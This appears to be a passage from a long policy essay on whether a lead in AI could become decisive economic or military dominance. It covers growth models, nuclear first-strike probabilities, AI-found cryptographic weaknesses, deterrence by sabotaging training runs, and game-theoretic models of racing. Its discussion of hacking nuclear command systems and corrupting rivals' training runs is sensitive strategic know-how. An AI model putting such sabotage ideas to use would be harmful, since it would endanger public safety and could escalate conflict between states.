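These shares depend heavily on how Sytsma chose λx, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62% of the draws positive. Within the model's ranges, a positive λx makes the gap grow whatever the other values are, so those runs were bound to diverge from the start.

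Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and two by the flywheel alone. From these counts, roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave λx a 20% chance of being positive should expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time instead of half the time.

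The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after rivals copy it. The last two numbers are largely guesses.

Sytsma also keeps λx constant for 20 years, which is probably a bigger problem. With λx at 0.25 and no other feedback, a leader that starts 10% ahead would be over a million times ahead after 20 years. Real feedback would surely weaken long before that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how human labour, compute for experiments or data could each become a bottleneck as AI improves. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, as they may well, some of the model's unlimited gaps would become very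 large but finite.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited until the leader was five times richer. The more effective policy was "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction of data centres. At medium strength, denial prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 6% of the runs with a positive λx and 68% of the runs without one. Strong denial raised these figures to 12% and 93%. A milder policy, which kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, worked at medium strength in under 1% of the runs with a positive λx and about 15% of those without one.

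This is because medium denial lowers λx by 0.04. If λx was 0.30, it becomes 0.26, and the gap still reinforces itself. When λx is already negative, the leader's advantage depends on successive steps of spending, building and learning, and the policy weakens several of them at once. Acting earlier also helped, and strong denial that started early enough prevented the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the runs with a positive λx. The figures for runs without a positive λx come from only about 80 cases, so small differences between them mean little.

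It is less clear how a follower would do any of this. The US restricts China's access to chips, and China is behind, but in Sytsma's simulations the weaker side restricts the stronger one. The simulations change the leader's parameters without modeling how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could cause that change. A follower that controlled an essential supplier like ASML might manage it.

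### The work AI can't do

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that the leader can control its AI and rely on it. In the model, effective labour is the number of human workers plus the number of AI workers, with each AI worker counted as 1 to 16 people, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding AI. When Sytsma relaxed the assumption of full replacement, a decisive economic advantage was still possible. But while people remain important, adding more AI produces less extra output, and every feedback loop that passes through deployment gets weaker.

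Many economists think this is the main reason to doubt explosive growth. Production consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so the scarcest ones limit the total. Free architectural drawings don't get a house built sooner if there aren't enough bricklayers. Economists call these scarce tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines suddenly did some tasks at no cost and without limit, and nothing else changed:

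new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of the economy that currently goes to those tasks, and σ measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. A low σ means plentiful software is a poor substitute for scarce plumbing. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third. The last column applies their formula to Davidson's threshold of half of world output, assuming that only the US benefits.

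| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive labour | US share of world output, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 53% |

With the value Jones and Tonetti use, 0.3, a US monopoly on unlimited cognitive labour would be worth a great deal but would leave the US far short of half the world economy. The US would pass half only if tasks could substitute for each other much more easily. The calculation probably understates the gain somewhat, because people whose work AI took over could move into the tasks that remained scarce. It also leaves out the new technology that so much cognitive labour would produce, which Davidson and Kokotajlo rely on.

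Jones and Tonetti include new technology in a second model, where automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have across private business since 1950, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If even 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

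The two results are too far apart to settle much. The historical measurements behind them are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true rate of automation was half their figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

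The longer historical record also suggests slow growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which Charles Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet never changed that rate for long. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that AI is likely to be transformative but argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

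Davidson could accept nearly all of this, since his argument starts when machines can do physical work too. The record is good evidence about the years before then, but not about what would follow, because no earlier technology could replace people at everything. Current robots still need supervision, and a leader that had superhuman AI but few capable robots would have to keep its lead until it had built them. It would also depend on foreign factories and workers for longer, which would give rivals more chances to copy its technology.

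Most forecasters don't expect explosive growth soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in each group was annual US growth of 2.5%, somewhat above official projections. Economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, but even in that scenario, experts expected growth of only around 4%. If the US grew at 4% and everyone else at 2.5%, the ratio between their economies would take more than 300 years to increase 100-fold.

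In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, while Davidson and Sytsma assume it can do all such tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only once the last task is automated, so the forecasters could be right about 4% and still be badly wrong about later growth.

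## Whether a lead in AI could become military dominance

A country ahead in AI wouldn't need to outgrow the rest of the world if it could disarm its rivals first. That might also be quicker, since wars can end in weeks while even very fast economic growth takes years.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans and working day and night. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a country two or three years ahead would have weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than its rival's.

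Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a lead in military technology can decide a war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and much better sensors. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

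On this arithmetic, a lead of a few months would be worth much less. Aschenbrenner thinks it could still be enough during an intelligence explosion, because the leader's AI might be far beyond human level while the follower's was still near it. The leader could then win with methods that need little or no new industry, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces or a few drones that threaten its leaders.

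The Gulf War does show how poorly troop numbers predict the result when one side has much better technology. But the coalition's members had spent decades building their equipment and training with it. They then took five months to move it to the region and bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days before the ground war began. A country that designed equally good weapons in a month would still have most of that work to do. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition sought only to get it out of Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power.

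### What the leader would have to do to a nuclear power

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that superintelligence must meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It must produce a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match gradual progress with their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere. It must also remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper assumes both conditions for the sake of argument, to show how dangerous a race would be if they held, so it offers little evidence that superintelligence could meet them.

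Removing the threat of retaliation is much harder than winning battles. The United States might well win an all-out war with China, but it isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. China is safe from such a war as long as it has what strategists call a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Better tanks and drones don't take that capability away. An article in Lawfare therefore argues that nuclear deterrence, more than AGI itself, is the most important element of the AGI race. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state might be able to coerce and dominate its adversaries.

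A simple calculation gives an idea of how good a first strike would have to be. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads. The attacker destroys each one before launch with probability p, and its missile defences stop each of the others with probability q. If every warhead's fate is independent, the chance that none gets through is

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))³⁰⁰

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted, of those launched | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that none lands |
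|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0% | 3 | 5% |
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Destroying 99% of the arsenal would be extremely difficult, and the attacker would still expect to lose about three cities. Good missile defence helps a great deal because a warhead gets through only if both the strike and the defence fail to stop it. The two probabilities of failure multiply, so neither the strike nor the defence has to be perfect.

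The attacker also can't know p and q in advance. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes in her summary that nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign against the actual target. The attacker's leaders would have to rely on simulations when deciding to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker has misunderstood how the enemy's submarines hide, its chance of complete success can't be above 90%, even if its calculations give a higher figure.

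This is a strong argument against a deliberate first strike by a cautious government. It is weaker if the leaders think they will lose everything by waiting, or if they trust their AI's predictions much more than any government now trusts its analysts. A government might also hope to get its way by threats alone, but that works only if its rival also believes in the first strike.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and command systems

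Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence in several ways at once. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the more restrained argument that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, and that a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

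Submarines are probably the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radio and most light, so finding them depends mainly on sound, and the ocean is huge and noisy. AI might detect faint patterns in data from many sensors that no person would notice. In a thought experiment by OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, so the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of its service life.

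The tenfold rate is an assumption, though, and scientific results would still have to be turned into a network of sensors in the ocean. Better processing also can't recover a signal the water has absorbed. The submarine's owner can use AI as well, to make its boats quieter, design decoys and plan less predictable patrols. A follower only a few months behind could probably do this nearly as well as the leader. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so the hunters would have to find every submarine.

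Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. These are large vehicles that carry missiles and survive by moving and by hiding in tunnels or forests. Satellites could watch more of their territory more often, and AI could search the images far faster than people can. But the attacker has to know where every launcher is at the same moment, and where each will be when the weapon arrives. Cheap decoys make this harder. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, concludes that first strikes become feasible if AI makes large space infrastructure dramatically cheaper and speeds up military research. That is a demanding condition, because the whole system would have to be in orbit before the attack.

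An attacker could instead try to stop the order to launch. This approach needs the least hardware of the three, so it fits best with a lead of a few months. But governments have prepared for the loss of their commanders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Hacking a nuclear command system could also provoke a launch, if the other side noticed and took it for the start of an attack.

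### How long it takes to build and deploy

Even the people who think AI could make a first strike possible mostly describe something that would take years to build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new weapon normally takes five years to design, four to test, and six to manufacture in quantity and train people to use. If AI makes design 100 times as fast and everything else four times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to about two and a half, which is still far longer than any lead a developer appears to have today. Finishing in six months would require testing, production and training to go more than 20 times as fast as normal.

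Organisations take time to change too. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a version of the interview summary, points out that testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy change much more slowly than technology, especially when a mistake could lead to nuclear retaliation. It grants that a very fast takeoff could still leave rivals little time to adapt.

History mostly supports the slower view. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy. They argue that such technologies change military power slowly and broadly, largely through the civilian industries that armies draw on. Commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, for example, but one of electricity's biggest military effects came decades later, when cheap power made it possible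 to smelt enough aluminium for huge fleets of aircraft. If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it best across its economy gains more than the one that invents it. Katzke and Futerman, who cite the paper, accept that rivals could then stay roughly equal in military power.

Like the record of economic growth, this history is a better guide to the first years after AGI, when a leader would still depend on existing factories and soldiers, than to a time when robots can build robots. This is a problem for the leader, because those first years are also when it is supposed to have its decisive lead.

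*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, also rejects the idea that AGI would automatically lead to dominance. It describes ways AGI could strengthen or weaken either the United States or China. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that even "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarmed an enemy, would not remove the limits on what force can achieve politically, and might make some of them worse.

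### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A purely digital capability avoids most of these delays, and an example appeared in December 2026. Public-key cryptography protects banking, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who found a fast solution could read other people's secrets and forge their signatures, which would take computing power but no new factories or soldiers.

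In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with the model Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods.

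The companies didn't name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

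So private companies had a capability of obvious military value before the government did, or at least before the government admitted to having it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, had to learn of these discoveries from the companies. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) recounts that the NSA disputed these reports on 8 December.

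Even if the NSA made no such request, the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company with a strategically important model might therefore not control it for long, as Bostrom expected.

The case, together with the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, also suggests that one American developer probably couldn't keep a mathematical breakthrough to itself for long. Two companies made the discoveries separately, and VandeHei says Google reported similar progress to a lesser extent. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders don't know whether the gap was days or months. It is much harder to tell whether other countries have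 made similar discoveries. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, which suggests that they thought China didn't already have it. But a government that found such a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret.

Defenders have some time to adapt, partly through luck. Cryptographers had already spent years preparing "post-quantum" standards for when quantum computers could break the old ones. The new standards rely on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. If the same discovery had come before these standards existed, defenders would have had nothing to switch to. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green had written in July that there could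 hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, as long as it didn't break all the hard problems at once (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Switching doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If information has to stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years and a working attack is z years away, some of it will leak when

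x + y > z

A government that completes the switch to quantum-resistant encryption in half a year and faces a working attack in two years is safe if its secrets only matter for a year, because the switch and the secrecy period add up to 1.5 years. If its secrets matter for ten years, most of what it has sent recently is exposed, and it can't do anything about that now. More generally, Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations need systems in which they can replace an algorithm quickly, because any algorithm may fail.

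None of this gave anyone a decisive advantage. Reading an enemy's messages can help win a war, but it doesn't disarm the enemy's submarines. Those who found the weaknesses also chose to warn the defenders. VandeHei says the secret held for months before the public warning, and in those months the US government knew about weaknesses that most other governments presumably didn't. An actor that wanted to exploit such weaknesses, and had no rival close behind, could have kept them secret for much longer.

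### What rivals could do before a lead became decisive

Rivals would have months or years of warning that a country was trying to build superintelligence, though perhaps not that it was about to succeed. They could spy on the project, steal its models or withhold supplies it needed. They could also make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, which may be the cheapest response. If the rival in the table doubled its arsenal to 600 warheads, it would cut an attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 74% to 55%, assuming the attacker could destroy 99% of the warheads and intercept 90% of the rest. The rival could also prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack, before its missiles were hit. That would protect its deterrent but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

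A rival that didn't trust these measures might attack first. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack could be rational for a state that expected to lose its security permanently. It could use hacking or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the leader would not risk a nuclear war in return. Suppose the rival thinks the leader will gain a decisive advantage with probability q if left alone, that an attack would prevent this with probability s, and that the attack would start a nuclear war with probability w. If it considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, attacking makes sense to it when

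s × q > w

With s at 50% and q at 60%, the rival would accept up to a 30% risk of nuclear war. If it thought q was only 2%, it would accept no more than 1%. So the more persuasively people argue that superintelligence will be decisive, the more reason they give rivals to attack. Officials in Beijing and Moscow can read what they write. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, who in 2024 called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991".

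Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race. Ignorance is no longer plausible, since American officials talk openly about a race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. But Chinese developers are close enough to reasonably hope to catch up, and this may be why nobody has attacked a data centre to stop a rival's AI project. If so, a wider American lead could make war more likely.

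Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that disagree about whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI. In that period, each side might have to decide from rumours and satellite photographs whether to attack. The Center for a New American Security already advises the US government to hold exercises on intervention, and Jacob Stokes, who works there, has called on the government to consider whether physical attacks could stop China from reaching AGI first.

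### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) proposed turning this danger into a source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

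Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence in that both depend on each side being vulnerable. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before its rival has built a dangerous AI system, so it needs to know how close the rival is to building one.

It is hard to tell from outside what a developer is using its computing power for. Satellites can show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. An internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT eleven days before Anthropic announced it, and the cryptography findings stayed private for months. CNAS warns that outsiders may not be able to observe the arrival of AGI. Spies could supply some of the missing information. If they can't, a state has to choose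 between the risk of attacking harmless projects and the risk of missing a dangerous one.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. "An aggressive bid for dominance" could mean a very large training run, a national project, or AI that does most AI research. These tend to develop gradually. For example, Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, and there was no obvious point at which a rival should have objected. States could agree on a threshold, such as a maximum amount of computing power for one training run, but better software would keep lowering the amount that was dangerous. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. At the end of 2026 the two are not easy to distinguish, because the companies closest to the frontier sell the same kinds of models they use for research.

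Sabotage may not achieve very much if the computing power is spread over many sites. Suppose a project needs T more months and an attack destroys a fraction f of its chips. If progress is proportional to the chips that are left, the delay is

T × f / (1 − f)

Losing a fifth of its chips would delay a project that is six months from its goal by six weeks, and losing half would delay it by six months. The project can keep copies of its models elsewhere, so it wouldn't have to start again. A six-month delay might let a follower that is three months behind overtake it, but the leader would rebuild, probably with better defences, and the follower would have to be ready to attack again. The follower would also be hacking a country whose AI was better than its own at defending computers.

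The more effectively sabotage deters a rival, the greater the risk of escalation. Quietly corrupting a training run is unlikely to start a war, but the victim may mistake it for an engineering failure, in which case it wouldn't deter anyone. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be a clear warning, but it would also be an act of war against a nuclear power. A threat to launch such a strike is credible only if the state making it fears the other side's AI more than it fears the response. Few governments seem to fear AI that much yet, so MAIM is probably a better description of how states might behave if they became convinced that superintelligence was close than of how they behave now.

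## How belief in a decisive advantage drives the race

Two developers can end up in a dangerous race for a decisive advantage even if no such advantage exists. If both believe that the first to build AGI will gain nearly all the benefits, both have a reason to cut safety work and hurry.

### A race that needs only a belief

Suppose two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate by taking less care. The chance of a disaster is zero if neither accelerates, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each loses 100 if there is a disaster. Without a disaster, AGI is worth 100 in total, and developers that move at the same pace expect 50 each.

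If a developer that accelerates alone gets the whole 100, its expected result is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

which beats the 50 it would get by holding back. If its rival accelerates, holding back brings −20, because the rival takes the prize and both share the risk. Accelerating too brings 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. The table gives a developer's expected result in each case, and adds a version in which a sole accelerator gets 60 and the other developer 40.

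| Sole accelerator gets | Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hold back | 50 | −20 |
| 100 | Accelerate | 60 | −10 |
| 60 | Hold back | 50 | 12 |
| 60 | Accelerate | 28 | −10 |

If the winner takes all, each developer does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and end at −10, when they could have had 50 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the split is 60 to 40, each developer does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither races.

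Suppose the true split is 60 to 40, but both developers believe that the winner takes all. Both accelerate, and since they move at the same pace, they end at −10, just as they would if they had been right. They don't discover their mistake, because neither sees what a developer would have got by accelerating alone.

Developers don't have to be certain that the race is winner-takes-all to accelerate. In this game, accelerating is the better choice once a sole accelerator's expected payoff exceeds 87.5. A developer that gives a 70% chance to winner-takes-all and 30% to the 60–40 split expects 88 from accelerating alone.

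### Small leads and hostile rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams also feel some "enmity", e, towards each other. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

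If the teams know each other's capabilities, it is fairly easy to work out how careful the leader can be. Let its lead in capability be Δ and its safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would rather let the leader win if s × (1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the winner's AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 50%, and a lead of 0.5 has the same effect as that fall in enmity. The dangerous case is a close race between enemies, and the leading American developers are only weeks apart.

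In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but drastically cut safety to win when they learn they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In *Racing to the precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which may be why information looks so harmful there.

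### When restraint is possible but fragile

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a deliberately neutral model for RAND. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still being first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

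(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 20%, the gain is 30, so the countries race unless the perceived cost is above 30. If A is 60, B is 40 and x is the same, the gain is 6, so a perceived cost above 6 is enough to change the game.

The prospect of great harm doesn't guarantee restraint, however. It turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change, but the same is true if both accelerate, because a country can't reduce the risk by slowing down alone. This follows from Abraham and colleagues' assumption that a single careless country creates all of the danger. In the game with the two developers, by contrast, a second developer accelerating doubled the risk, so a developer that expected a 60–40 split held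 back even against a racing rival.

Trust therefore matters a great deal in the RAND model. Two governments that both fear a disaster more than they want the prize could still race because each expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such governments need ways to verify each other's behaviour.

They also consider a version in which the countries keep investing until AGI arrives, with a chance p each round that it doesn't. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when the baseline pace earns enough in the meantime:

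baseline return − return from accelerating alone > ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) × (1 − p) / p

In the winner-takes-all example with a cost of 10, the baseline pace must yield 2.2 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 20 more if the chance is 50%. So people who think AGI is near have more reason to race than people who expect the same prize later. If the countries can react to each other, they can also deter racing by threatening to race forever after one betrayal, but that threat is weak when there may be no next round.

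### The "suicide region"

In the two-developer game, holding back is always the better choice if the loss from a disaster exceeds 150, so a bad enough disaster would deter both developers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this deterrence fails once a race is under way.

In Tan's model, two countries are ready to deploy AGI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. The leader pays a cost I to deploy, and the follower gets a share S of the value. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is

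(1 − 2S)πV − I

The cost of a disaster, D, does not affect whether a country prefers going first to going second, because both countries suffer the disaster whoever causes it. Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster costs 1,000, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes all. Each country prefers going first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 262.5. Between those values lies the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects a loss. If a disaster cost 2,000 instead, the first threshold would stay at 12.5 and the second would rise to 512.5, widening the region.

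A developer has a stronger incentive to deploy first if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If its own AI would be 80% safe and the rival's only 70%, going first reduces the expected loss by 100. The developer would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and thinks Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all justified their work by similar reasoning.

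Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one country doesn't deploy now, the other will, with at least the same risk. Each country can therefore choose between going first and going second, but neither can choose for everyone to wait. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, which covers the decision before the race begins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh, also from 2026, in which high risk does rule out perpetual racing, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The paper also separates the pressure to race into several parts, including impatience and the harm that each firm's risk does to others.

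| Model | Where the risk comes from | What a worse disaster does |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, above | Each accelerator adds to it | Ends the race if it costs more than 150 |
| Abraham and colleagues | One accelerator causes all of it | Makes mutual restraint stable, but doesn't guarantee it |
| Tan | Someone deploys, whatever the other does | Nothing |

The models differ mainly on whether one side can lower the total risk by holding back. Holding back probably can't help much if an equally careless rival is two weeks behind. It can help more if the rival depends on copying that side's AI models, or would slow down too.

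Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't stop a race, because the prize stays the same. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test of this prediction. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and Amodei cited the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, but no leading developer left the race.

Sharing the prize would help, since a follower that expects a good share has less to fear. With the numbers above, though, the follower would need about 49% of the value for the leader to wait as long as is best for both. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which nobody could pay if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

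### More competitors, less safety

The models so far mostly involve two sides. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model what happens when more firms compete. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. A plausible reason is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, which is less likely with more competitors.

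If the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on AGI's safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. Limits on computing power therefore don't necessarily reduce risk.

Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can all help in some versions of the model. But mergers would leave fewer people in control of AGI.

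### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the view it opposes as four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or probably will. Someone who accepts all four can agree that racing is dangerous and still think losing would be worse.

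Most American advocates have China in mind. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity* warns that the Chinese Communist Party could use AGI to repress people at home, speed up its hacking and sell foreign governments services with hidden back doors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

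A second argument is that a lead gives more time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country two years ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead, while one only two months ahead could not. Fast progress may also help safety research directly, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models could do some of the research.

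A country can slow down to work on safety and stay ahead only if its lead is long enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With a lead of only about three months, the US would fall well behind if it spent a year on safety alone, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to copy.

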